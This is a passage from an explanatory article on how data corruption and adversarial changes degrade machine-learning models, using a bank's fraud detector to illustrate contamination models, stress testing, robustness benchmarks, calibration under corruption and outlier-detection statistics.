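where n is no larger than ε and c can be anything. The small movement, the replacement value and the choice of which inputs to replace may all depend on x and on one another. This dependence is what allows the description to cover an attacker as well as a random fault. If ε is zero, only replacement remains, and if ρ is zero, only small movements remain. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adopts the same two-step reading.

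The two software faults together correspond to an ε of one cent and a ρ of 1%. But many corruptions can be described correctly in more than one way. If fifty frauds are lowered by €5, the change fits either an ε of €5 with nothing replaced or a ρ of 0.5% with nothing else moved. Aolaritei and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. Many combinations of ε and ρ made their prediction sets wide enough, and they had no automatic way to choose one. Even when they added the noise to images themselves, the ε their theory gave was too large to be useful, so they chose a smaller one by hand. Setting ρ was easy because they knew what share of the labels they had corrupted. The bank's repair tickets can similarly supply a reasonable ρ for each fault, but choosing ε takes more judgement.

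Nietert and colleagues use a related model that limits the average movement of the inputs that are not replaced, instead of the largest movement. They also swap the letters, writing ε for the fraction and ρ for the distance. Limiting only the average lets an attacker concentrate the movement on a few inputs. An average of 2.5 cents over 10,000 payments allows €250 of movement in total, which is enough to lower 50 frauds by €5 each, or a single one by €250. Nietert and colleagues also found that the clean distribution is harder to recover when both kinds of corruption occur at once. If there are only small movements, the corrupted data are already as good an estimate as one can get, and if there are only replacements, a standard filtering method is enough, but the combination needed a new algorithm.

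### What the bank's summary statistics show

The cents fault raises the bank's expected average payment from €50 to

0.99 × €50 + 0.01 × €5,000 = €99.50.

The spread increases even more. Multiplying an amount by 100 multiplies its square by 10,000, so the average squared amount grows by a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 101. If the standard deviation is normally €200, it rises to about €2,070.

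The median barely moves. Aolaritei and colleagues show that, within a Lévy-Prokhorov ball, a quantile can rise at most to the quantile whose level is ρ higher in P, plus ε. With a ρ of 1% and an ε of zero, the median can rise no further than the 51st percentile of normal payments, and it reaches that limit only if all the replaced payments come from the lower half. The cents fault picks its payments at random, so the median rises only to about the 50.5th percentile. If the normal median is €30 and the 51st percentile is €31, the median rises by roughly 50 cents. The same formula does not limit the 99th percentile, which can become arbitrarily large when 1% of the data is arbitrary.

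Now suppose that fraudsters lower all 50 of their payments from €502 to €497. The average changes by

50 × €5 ÷ 10,000 = €0.025.

With a standard deviation of €200, the average of 10,000 payments varies by about €2 from day to day by chance, 80 times as much as the corruption changes it. The median doesn't change, since the corrupted payments were all above it before and still are.

The earlier baseline for the model was 40 frauds caught and 60 honest payments wrongly flagged. If it relied on the €500 boundary for all 40, the outcomes compare as follows:

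| | Normal day | 1% of amounts in cents | 50 frauds lowered by €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | €50.00 | €99.50 | €49.975 |
| Standard deviation | €200 | About €2,070 | €199.94 |
| Median | €30 | About €30.50 | €30 |
| Frauds caught | 40 of 50 | About 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | At least 98.3% | 98.9% |

The last column shows a worst case, but it follows from a general rule. If Q is within total variation distance ρ of P, the probability of any event changes by at most ρ. This includes the event that the model makes a wrong prediction, so overall accuracy can fall by at most ρ. The attack changes 0.5% of payments, so it can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and here it lowers it by 0.4 points. Recall can fall by far more than ρ, because frauds make up only 0.5% of payments and a corruption that changes 0.5% of payments can change every fraud. A small ρ therefore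 guarantees less about performance on rarer cases.

The choice of statistic thus depends on the corruption and on the purpose. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, call an estimate robust if it changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution. The mean meets this definition when all inputs move, because moving every payment by at most €5 moves the mean by at most €5. It fails when inputs are replaced, because a single replacement payment can be arbitrarily large. Chao and Dobriban note that contamination calls for methods such as the median, but they prove that when every observation may move, the sample mean is the best possible estimator of a normal distribution's centre under squared error, however large the movement. If every payment drops by €5, the data look the same as uncorrupted data from a population that spends €5 less,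 and no other way of averaging can distinguish the two.

The median is the better measure of typical spending by a bank's customers because the cents fault hardly affects it. The mean is better for detecting the fault because it changes more. Neither statistic helps with the lowered frauds.

### Why held-out validation gives no warning

An error rate of 1% on held-out data means that the model's mistakes together have a probability of 1% under P. It does not limit how often they will occur under Q. An attacker who repeats one misclassified input, as described earlier, raises the error rate on that traffic to 100%. If the copies make up a share q of all traffic, the overall error rate is

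(1 − q) × 1% + q × 100%.

If the attack supplies 10% of the inputs (q = 10%), the overall error rate is 10.9%. A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of the 1% error rate but does not rule out the attack, which needs only one mistake. A model with a 1% error rate makes about 100 mistakes on 10,000 held-out inputs.

A thief may also find a mistake quickly, because the bank's model misses 10 of 50 frauds. If the thief's attempts resemble ordinary frauds and vary at random, it should take five tries on average to get one through. The thief can then repeat that one until the bank notices.

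Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters. On held-out letters, a random forest had an error rate of 3.6% and a small neural network 1.3%. To imitate a spammer, they searched 3,000 further examples of each letter for the first one that a classifier got wrong. They made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing a single pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 256, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary letters. If the changes do not alter the random forest's answers, it gets every near-copy of its own mistakes wrong, so its error rate on that mixture is about 52%, the average of 3.6% and 100%.

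Letting the classifier abstain did not solve the problem. SelectiveNet, a neural network that can decline to classify an image, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% in the adversarial test. The higher figure probably covers only the near-copies, because half of the test set was ordinary letters, which the network almost never misclassified. When Goldwasser and colleagues mixed in upper-case letters instead, SelectiveNet rejected nearly half of the images and kept its error rate at 0.81%. The capitals were easier to reject because they looked less like ordinary letters than the near-copies did.

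Checking each near-copy's distance from known examples would also reveal no problem. But the distribution as a whole has changed greatly, because half of its probability is now in eight tiny clusters.

### When both halves of the data share a fault

So far, P has accurately represented normal conditions. Held-out validation can also mislead if P itself contains a fault, because a random split puts the fault in both the training and held-out data, and the model scores highly by exploiting it.

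In *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, Galal (2026) found such a fault in Edge-IIoTset, a widely used collection of normal and malicious network traffic from industrial devices. When a packet lacked a certain field, the dataset's creators recorded a zero. But they processed the normal and malicious traffic separately, and one process wrote the zero as "0" while the other wrote it as "0.0". Researchers who follow the dataset's instructions treat seven of the columns as categorical, so "0" and "0.0" become different categories. In four of those columns, the spelling alone separated every malicious row from every normal one.

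Galal followed the instructions and trained six standard classifiers on the smaller version of the dataset, which has 157,800 rows. Five classifiers had an accuracy of exactly 1.0000 on all 15 splits, and the sixth averaged 0.99998. On the larger version, with 2.2 million rows, all six scored 1.0000. After Galal wrote every zero the same way and made some smaller corrections, accuracy on the smaller version ranged from 87.4% for the weakest model, naive Bayes, to 97.5% for the best. Since 84.6% of the rows are malicious, a program that labels every row malicious would be almost as accurate as naive Bayes. The smaller corrections, such as removing duplicate rows, may account for part of the drop. Galal did not test each of them separately, but duplicates made up only 0.52% of the data.

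A live system would presumably use one process for all its traffic and write every missing field the same way. If it wrote "0", a model that had learned the spelling rule from those four columns would classify attacks as normal. The data would look the same to a person or to software that reads the column as numbers, because 0 and 0.0 are equal, but a model that reads categories would no longer receive the value it associated with attacks. The bank could make the same mistake if it exported confirmed frauds from its investigators' system as "480.00" and honest payments from its main database as "480".

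Repeating the validation with new random splits could not have revealed the problem, because every split contained it. Galal suggests several reasons why nobody reported it for four years. Pandas, which most researchers use to load such tables, converts both spellings to the same number by default, so the columns look normal. The instructions came from the dataset's creators, and few people investigate a score above 99% because it looks like success. A deliberately weak model is a useful check here. Naive Bayes should struggle with a hard problem, so its perfect score suggested that the answer was hidden in the inputs.

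Galal then rebuilt the dataset from the original recordings, processing them all the same way. No single column was now enough to tell malicious traffic from normal traffic, but random splits still overestimated accuracy. A random forest reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on normal and on malicious traffic) of 99.9% on a random split. It did about as well when Galal withheld all the normal traffic of one soil, water or pH sensor from training and tested on that traffic. But balanced accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing, when the withheld traffic came from the device that used Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment. Only one Modbus device was available, so this result may not hold for others.

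## Measuring before release how much the model loses

Held-out data contain few of the corruptions in the bank's inventory, so the bank has to add them itself. In a stress test, engineers damage labelled inputs in a specified way, run the model on the original and damaged versions, and compare its errors. They leave the labels unchanged, so they still know the right answers.

### Running the test

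1. Set aside labelled payments that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on them and record its recall, false alarms and calibration. These figures are the clean baseline.
3. Copy the raw records and apply one corruption from the inventory to the copies.
4. Pass the copies through the usual pipeline and the unchanged model, and measure again.
5. Repeat with other sizes and shares, and with several random choices of which records to damage.

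Engineers should introduce the corruption in the raw records because later steps may spread it. If they duplicate a payment there, for example, the pipeline also raises that card's hourly count, as it would in production.

One day of data contains only 50 frauds, so a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. With 100 days and 5,000 frauds, the standard error is about 0.6 points. Testing on the same payments before and after damaging them removes more of the noise. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a rule-based model for tables, follows this design by giving every model in its comparison the same clean test set and the same damaged copies, in which 25% or 50% of the values are missing or the numbers contain added noise. FlagGAM's own model lost the least on average. However, a model that guesses at random would lose nothing, and the paper points out that the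 loss measures degradation, not performance on damaged data.

If a fault strikes records at random and the model scores each payment separately, engineers can corrupt every record once and calculate the effect of any smaller share. When a share ρ of payments arrives corrupted,

recall = (1 − ρ) × recall on clean frauds + ρ × recall on corrupted frauds.

The same formula works for the false alarm rate. Suppose that when every amount is in cents, the bank's model catches 90% of frauds but also flags 30% of honest payments. If this fault affects 1% of payments, the share in the inventory, recall is 80.1%, close to the baseline of 80%, but false alarms rise from 60 to about 89 a day.

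### Choosing realistic corruptions

The inventory gives a starting share and size for each corruption. Since both are estimates, it makes sense to also test half and double those values, and to keep raising them until the losses become unacceptable. The cents fault always multiplies amounts by 100, so only its share needs to vary. For the fraudsters who lower their amounts by 8%, the bank might try 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. If recall drops sharply between 8% and 16%, a small error in the inventory could matter a great deal.

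Published test suites have to be more generic. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in tables, adds noise in proportion to each column's normal spread, deletes values, multiplies some columns by a drift factor and replaces categories with "unknown" or a random alternative. These changes are a reasonable default for a team with no repair tickets.

Deciding which records to damage is harder. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) defines an injected error by its type, its rate and its mechanism, the rule that determines where errors occur. Errors may be independent of the data, as with the random 1% of amounts recorded in cents. They may depend on another column, as when only one processor's payments lose their merchant category. Or they may depend on the value itself, as when a terminal cuts off the first digit of any amount above €999.

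The choice of mechanism can change the result considerably. Suppose the bank's model catches 80% of frauds when the merchant category is present and 40% when it is missing. If engineers delete the category from a random 20% of payments, recall falls from 80% to 72%. But suppose the processor whose lookup fails also handles 20% of payments, mostly for online shops, and half of all frauds pass through it. Recall then falls to 60%, a loss of 20 percentage points instead of the 8 measured by the random test.

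Past faults can show which mechanism to use. In *MechDetect*, Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025) start from a table and a record of which values in one column were wrong. They train a classifier to predict the positions of the errors from the whole table, then train it again with the positions shuffled. If the classifier does no better with the real positions, the errors are probably random. Otherwise they train it without the affected column, and if it does worse than with the whole table, the errors probably depend on that column's own values. In tests on 101 datasets, the method identified the mechanism correctly about 89% of the time.

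Jung and colleagues ran those tests with the correct values available. When they used only the damaged tables, the method almost never classified random gaps as random. The bank has the correct values for any fault it has repaired, provided that it kept the data from both before and after the repair. Few organisations publish both versions. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say they generated realistic errors with language models because varied real-world error datasets are scarce.

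### Results for tables

Experiments with dirty data can test different things depending on where the errors are. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes errors in the training data, in the data the model receives after training, and in both. A stress test of a finished model adds errors only to the data it receives after training.

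*Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (Maurino, 2026) proposes a profile that is built by corrupting only the training data. The profile summarises how a model's score changes with the share of corrupted values. It gives the correlation between the two, the average change relative to the clean score, and the slope of each stretch where the score rises or falls. Maurino used data on 12,330 visits to an online shop, of which 15.5% ended in a purchase, and corrupted from 0% to 80% of the values in steps of 20 percentage points. The score was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct. Combining 14 types of classifier with various errors and columns gave 728 scenarios, each run 30 times.

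Only 44 scenarios showed a statistically clear change averaging more than 5%, and in 40 of them the errors improved the score. Thirty-four of the 44 involved one classifier, a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent. In one case, outliers in a single column raised its F1 by 87% on average, although the score collapsed once more than 60% of the values were outliers. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the score on clean data must have been about 0.54 or less. Maurino suggests the outliers may have made the rare purchases easier to separate. Alternatively, the model may have been badly configured to begin with, because every classifier ran with default settings.

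These results don't show that errors in production are harmless. A model trained on damaged data can learn to rely less on the damaged column, but the bank's model already relies on it when the fault begins. The bank can still use Maurino's profile by drawing the same curve with errors in the test data. Maurino found that the score rarely moves in one direction throughout, so a curve is more informative than a single point.

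Papastergios and Gounaris (2025), in *Out in the Wild*, cover the case where the training data is clean and the inputs are damaged. They studied TabPFN, a model that receives labelled examples and new rows together and needs no separate training for each table. On 67 datasets, they damaged 10%, 20% or 40% of rows by deleting values, multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, or swapping categories. They measured the effect on TabPFN's internal representation of each row, not on its final predictions. Errors changed the representations of clean rows as well as damaged ones, and cleaning the labelled examples usually reduced the change. The mixing formula for recall is therefore unreliable for a model like TabPFN, because one row's score can depend on other rows.

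When a language model analyses a table, a single bad row can spoil its answer about the whole table. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 53 questions about real tables, such as the average taxi fare per mile, and programs that damage up to 10% of the rows. To answer correctly, a model must first repair or drop the damaged rows. The prompt warned the models about all five types of error, and the models could run Python code. The results below are shares of exactly correct answers on tables of about 8,000 tokens.

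| Error in the table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Missing values | 50.9% | 73.6% | 37.7% |
| Bad values, such as −1 or "TEST" | 54.7% | 54.7% | 41.5% |
| Outliers | 83.3% | 64.6% | 60.4% |
| Inconsistent formats | 79.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Contradictions between columns | 41.1% | 44.6% | 30.4% |

The best model on clean tables was not the best on tables with missing values, so clean accuracy was a poor basis for choosing a model. The drops are larger than random errors would cause, because Gu and colleagues designed each error so that a calculation that ignores it gives a wrong answer or fails. Much stronger models have since replaced all three and may score considerably higher.

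### Results for images and text

Modern corruption benchmarks go back to ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They took the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and applied noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at increasing levels of severity. Researchers still use ImageNet-C to compare models. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a general-purpose image model and reports that it was the most robust of several such models on the benchmark.

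Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found in *VLM-RobustBench* that a distortion graded as more severe because it looks worse to a person is often no harder for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 11 models from four families under 133 settings. On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, a severe reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild glass-like blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. A careless resizing step in a pipeline could therefore lower accuracy more than a dirty camera, and engineers looking at the pictures might not notice.

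The size of a drop also depends on how much the model was using the image. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images. On MMBench, the model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% with images and about 40% without, and its worst drop was 26.3 points. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, university-style questions, it scored 31.5% with images and about 24% without. The images added little to that score, so the worst drop was smaller, at 7.4 points. Before concluding that a model resists errors in the merchant category, the bank's engineers should likewise delete the whole column and see whether the model's results change.

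*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connects the language model GLM-5.3 to an image encoder. On MMMU-Pro, the combined model scored about 62.9% on clean images and between 63.2% and 64.7% at three levels of light noise. These differences could be due to chance.

Other recent models still lose accuracy when their input is heavily damaged. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 models on 273 questions that combine text, pictures and sound. At the highest severity, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 73.6% with image noise and to 72.6% with words deleted from the text. Shuffled words lowered it to 75.5% and typing errors to 79.9%, but reduced image resolution did not lower it.

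After heavy damage, the original answer may no longer be right. Kang and colleagues had people check the damaged pictures and recordings, and discarded the fifth or so that people could no longer interpret. They did not check each damaged text this way, so some of the loss from deleted words may come from questions that nobody could answer. The bank has the same problem if it deletes so many fields that its own investigators could no longer recognise a fraud. The resulting loss is real, but a better model could not avoid it.

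### Searching for the worst case

Testing a model on randomly corrupted inputs shows how it handles faults. To imitate an attacker, a tester limits the size of the change to each input and searches within that limit for a change that causes an error. The test counts an input as correct only if the model classifies the original correctly and the search finds no such change. For a classifier f and a limit ε, robust accuracy is the share of inputs x, with correct label y, for which f(x + δ) = y for every change δ no larger than ε.

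Suppose the bank's model catches 40 of the day's 50 frauds. Each of those 40 could take 20 other forms, with slightly different amounts, merchants or hours, that would suit the thief equally well, and the model would miss 2 of the 20. If each thief picks one form at random, the model catches 36 of the 50 frauds, a recall of 72%. If each can try five forms, it catches about 22, or 44%. If each can try all 20, it catches none. The same model's recall therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows, and the bank has to choose that number. Its limit on refused payments per card is a good guide.

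Image researchers usually assume an attacker with many attempts and full access to the model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. It ranks each model by its lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other known attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The top model classifies 93.68% of the original photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack.

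Making a model resistant to these attacks worsens its performance on clean data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models, all trained to resist attacks, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Average clean accuracy lost against ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
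| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column is approximate for the two CIFAR datasets because about half of the comparisons use a related design where no exact match was available. Bunzel found exact matches for all the ImageNet models. A company whose attackers don't make such subtle changes would get little benefit in return for this loss.

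### Why a fixed attack gives too high a score

An attack can miss harmful changes, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports an ImageNet model that scored 69.6% on clean images, 48.4% under a single standard attack and 42.4% under the stronger AutoAttack, with the same images and the same budget.

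The problem is worse when developers know the attack in advance, because a defence may obstruct that attack's search without removing the model's errors. MeanSparse, a technique that adds an operation to an already trained network, seemed to improve the top CIFAR-10 model, raising its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack designed against MeanSparse reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the model's score without MeanSparse. Similarly, on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, an apparent rise from 42.67% to 44.78% became a fall to 42.25%. *RobustBench*, the paper that presents the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks for this reason.

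Testing with fixed attacks can be even more misleading on tabular data. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) builds attacks against one model and tries them on others. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a clean accuracy of 67.9% on LCLD, a dataset of loans. Attacks built against the model STG reduced this to 58.5%, while attacks built against the model VIME reduced it to 10.2%. A lender that tested only the STG attacks would have reported a loss of about 9 points instead of 58.

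The bank's best substitute for an adaptive attack is to have a colleague who knows how the model and its checks work, and who has a thief's tools, try to get test payments through. The result is still an upper limit, but a more realistic one.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Lost accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence falls as well, because the bank can send uncertain cases to a person. The usual summary is expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

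ECE = sum over groups of (group size ÷ N) × |group accuracy − group confidence|.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on 100 photographs of food, with four possible answers for each. Most kinds of damage to the images had little effect. But when Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The confidence it stated in words fell by only 2.9 percentage points, to 87%. The calibration error was 0.65, almost exactly the difference between 87% and 22%.

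Ferdous also recorded the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, which users normally don't see. Under moderate damage, this was much better than the model's stated confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones. With brightness at 30%, the model got 92 of the 100 photographs right, and a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in 92% of pairs. For stated confidence the figure was 61%, not clearly better than chance. In the darkest photographs, where the bank would most need a warning, the figure for word probability also fell, to 62%, and the probabilities dropped by less than 6 points on average.

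Temperature scaling is a common correction that adjusts all of a model's confidences by one factor. When Ferdous fitted this factor on clean photographs, the calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones. Good calibration on clean held-out data is therefore no evidence of good calibration under corruption, which the stress test has to measure separately.

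Ferdous's samples are small and both models have only about 2 billion parameters, but larger models have been overconfident too. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues in which GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus remained overconfident and became less well calibrated as image quality fell. Models that declined to answer more often were better calibrated.

Corruption can even raise a model's accuracy while making its confidence a worse guide to which answers are correct. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five severities and found that mild corruption sometimes had this effect. They had chosen 849 questions from a pool of 4,000, partly because small models' answers to them changed under corruption. On such unstable questions, some wrong answers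 will become right by luck. Sui and colleagues therefore recommend separating the questions that the model originally got right from those it got wrong. For the bank, this means counting newly missed frauds and newly caught ones separately, because the total could stay at 40 even if the model missed ten new frauds and caught ten it had previously missed.

### Corruptions nobody listed, and how often each occurs

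A stress test covers only the corruptions that someone thought to inject. A team would be unlikely to list the difference between "0" and "0.0" that Galal found in the network traffic data. Researchers also test a narrow range of inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, surveyed 26 papers on choosing test inputs for neural networks. Eleven covered adversarial inputs, eight covered corrupted ones and only two covered natural shifts. Of the 26 papers, 23 used images, so a team that borrows its tests from this literature will learn more about how its model handles corrupted images than about how it handles failed lookups.

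Testing faults separately may also fail to predict their combined effect. When Kang and colleagues combined heavy image noise with damaged text, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text, and the researchers did not establish why. The ten rows in the bank's inventory make 45 possible pairs, so it is more practical to test only those with a common cause, such as a software release that changes both the amounts and the merchant numbers.

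The stress test also doesn't measure how often each corruption will happen or how long it will last. Suppose that in the test the model misses 10 extra frauds a day when the lookup fails and 15 a day when fraudsters successfully change tactics. If the lookup fails once a year and engineers repair it within half a day, the model misses at most 5 extra frauds a year. If the new tactic works for 20 days before it shows up in the labels, the model misses 300 extra frauds. These frequencies and durations are least certain for attacks, because fraudsters repeat whatever gets through.

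## Checking each input as it arrives

Once the model is in use, the bank can check each payment before acting on the prediction. The checks range from comparing one field with a fixed limit, which takes the least compute, to running a second neural network, which takes the most. It makes sense to run them in that order, because a payment with a negative amount needs no further analysis.

### Rules for fields and records

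Type and range rules need no statistics. For example, the amount must be a number above zero, the hour must be between 0 and 23, and the country must be on a list. These rules stop impossible values, text in number fields and lookups that return nothing, but they miss wrong values that are possible, such as the default category "other".

The cents fault shows how hard it can be to choose a limit. An upper limit of €8,000 stops only the faulty payments whose true amount is above €80. A limit of €3,000 stops those whose true amount is above €30, which is about half of the day's 100 faulty payments, because the median payment is €30. But it also stops the 20 or so normal payments a day that really are above €3,000.

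Rules that compare fields catch errors that no single field reveals. If the terminal's clock gives a purchase time twelve hours before the payment reached the bank, the clock is probably wrong. If the pipeline includes the date of the last update with the merchant's fraud count, a rule can detect that the table is out of date. Two payments with the same identifier are probably one payment stored twice.

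Someone has to think of these rules, and they can be wrong. A plausible rule, such as one that no card may be used in two countries within an hour, fails when a customer buys lunch in Paris while an American company renews her subscription.

### Scores for a single value

Statistical scores take their limits from past data. The z-score counts how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean:

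z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

A common rule flags values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. In normally distributed data, about one value in 370 is that far away, according to the website Statistics By Jim. A bank that applied the rule to one normally distributed field in 10,000 payments a day would flag about 27 of them even if nothing was wrong.

Tukey's fences use quartiles instead. If a quarter of the values lie below Q1 and a quarter above Q3, the rule flags anything outside the range

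Q1 − k(Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + k(Q3 − Q1).

The statistician John Tukey proposed k = 1.5, and k = 3 for values that are "far out". With k = 3, only about two in a million normally distributed values fall outside the fences, according to rafalab's *Robust summaries*. It gives a height recorded as 180 inches, or 15 feet, as an example of a value outside them.

Both scores can detect the cents fault, at least for larger purchases, but they cannot detect a fraud whose amount was lowered from €502 to €497, because €497 is an ordinary amount.

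### How outliers can hide one another

Outliers in the data used to set a limit can make the limit too high to catch them. MIT's lecture distinguishes anomaly detection, which compares a new input with clean data, from outlier detection, in which the available data may already contain outliers. The bank is doing outlier detection if it recalculates its limits every night from the day's payments. On a normal day, the three-standard-deviation limit is €50 + 3 × €200 = €650. After a day of the cents fault, the mean is €99.50 and the standard deviation about €2,070, so the limit rises to about €6,300. A €40 purchase recorded as 4,000 was far above the old limit but is below the new one, an effect statisticians call masking.

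In a small sample, masking can hide every outlier. Suppose a café takes twelve payments one morning. Nine are recorded correctly in euros, as 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, and three are recorded in cents, as 400, 500 and 600. The mean is 129 and the standard deviation is about 228. The largest value is only (600 − 129) ÷ 228, or 2.07, standard deviations above the mean, so the three-standard-deviation rule flags nothing. With ten payments or fewer, the rule could not flag any value, because no z-score in a sample of n values can exceed (n − 1) ÷ √n.

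The remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. The modified z-score is

0.6745 × (x − median) ÷ MAD,

where the factor 0.6745 makes it comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data are normal. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, recommend flagging values above 3.5 in either direction. The café's median is 6. Nine of the twelve payments lie within 3 of it, and the MAD is 2.

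| Recorded amount | z-score | Modified z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.53 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 1.19 | 133 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 167 |
| 600 | 2.07 | 200 |

Like the median, the MAD stays within the range of the ordinary values as long as fewer than half of the values are corrupt.

The difference also shows up in less extreme data. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* analyzes 54 measurements with a mean of 2.32 and a standard deviation of 1.18. The three largest are 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01, and the three-standard-deviation rule flags only 6.01. A test for a single outlier finds none at the 5% level, because the other two large values inflate the standard deviation. The extreme Studentized deviate test, which allows for several outliers, finds all three. The modified z-score, computed from a median of 2.095 and a MAD of 0.545, also flags all three.

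Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* warns that the MAD can flag values that are not extreme. If more than half of the values are identical, the MAD is zero and the score is useless. That would happen with the card's hourly count of payments, which is usually one.

Payment amounts are also far from normally distributed, with many small purchases and a few very large ones. If their MAD were €20, the modified z-score would flag everything above about €134. The usual fix is to score the logarithm of the amount instead. If half of all payments lie within a factor of two of the median, this raises the limit to about €1,100, which is more reasonable but would still flag some genuine purchases every day.

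### Unusual combinations of ordinary values

Suppose the model receives the number of purchases made with a card in the past month and the total spent. Both are on a logarithmic scale and roughly normal, with a correlation of 0.9, since people who buy more often usually spend more. One card has a count 2 standard deviations above average and a total 2 standard deviations below. About one value in 20 is at least that far from the mean, so neither value is unusual on its own, but it is unusual for a card to have so many purchases and so little spending.

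The Mahalanobis distance D measures this. For a record x, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much the fields vary and how closely they move together),

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With two standardised fields u and v and correlation r, this becomes

D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) ÷ (1 − r²).

For the odd card, u = 2 and v = −2, so D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 = 80. A card 2 standard deviations above average on both fields has a D² of only 4.2. For normally distributed data with two fields, D² exceeds 13.8 once in a thousand records and 80 about four times in a billion billion, so in practice this combination never occurs by chance. The table of totals may have stopped updating, or someone may be testing a stolen card with tiny purchases.

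Outliers can mask one another here too by inflating the covariance matrix, so statisticians often estimate the matrix from the most tightly grouped three quarters of the data. The formula also suits only data that form a single cluster. If a music service charges €10 a month or €100 a year, and the data contain equal numbers of each payment, a payment of €55 is average and has a distance of zero, although the service has never charged that amount.

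A nearest-neighbour score easily detects this payment. The score is the average distance from a record to its k closest records in the reference data, and the closest past payment here is €45 away. The method requires storing the reference data, searching it for every payment, and deciding how to compare euros with hours. It also misses a fault that has already produced many similar records in the reference data, because each new faulty record then has close neighbours.

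The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, detects outliers without computing distances. It works because a few random cuts are usually enough to separate an outlier from the rest of the data.

1. Draw a small random sample of the data.
2. Pick a field at random, and a random value between its minimum and maximum in the sample.
3. Divide the records into those below that value and those above it.
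4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each part until every record is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.
5. Build many such trees, and average the number of cuts that it takes to isolate a given record.

Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example in which it takes 12 cuts to isolate an ordinary point and only 4 to isolate an outlier. The method converts the average number of cuts h into a score of 2^(−h ÷ c), where c is the average for the sample size used. For samples of 256 records, c is about 10.2, so 4 cuts give a score of 0.76 and 12 cuts give 0.44. Small samples keep the method fast. They also reduce masking, because few outliers land in the same sample, and swamping, in which outliers cause a test to flag ordinary points too.

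*On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that isolation forests are effective at finding geometrically isolated points, but notes that their statistical properties are still poorly understood. The proof does not cover the near-copies of a successful fraud described earlier, because they are not isolated.

For images and other inputs with thousands of values, an autoencoder is another option. This neural network compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct ordinary inputs, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

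### Scores from the model itself

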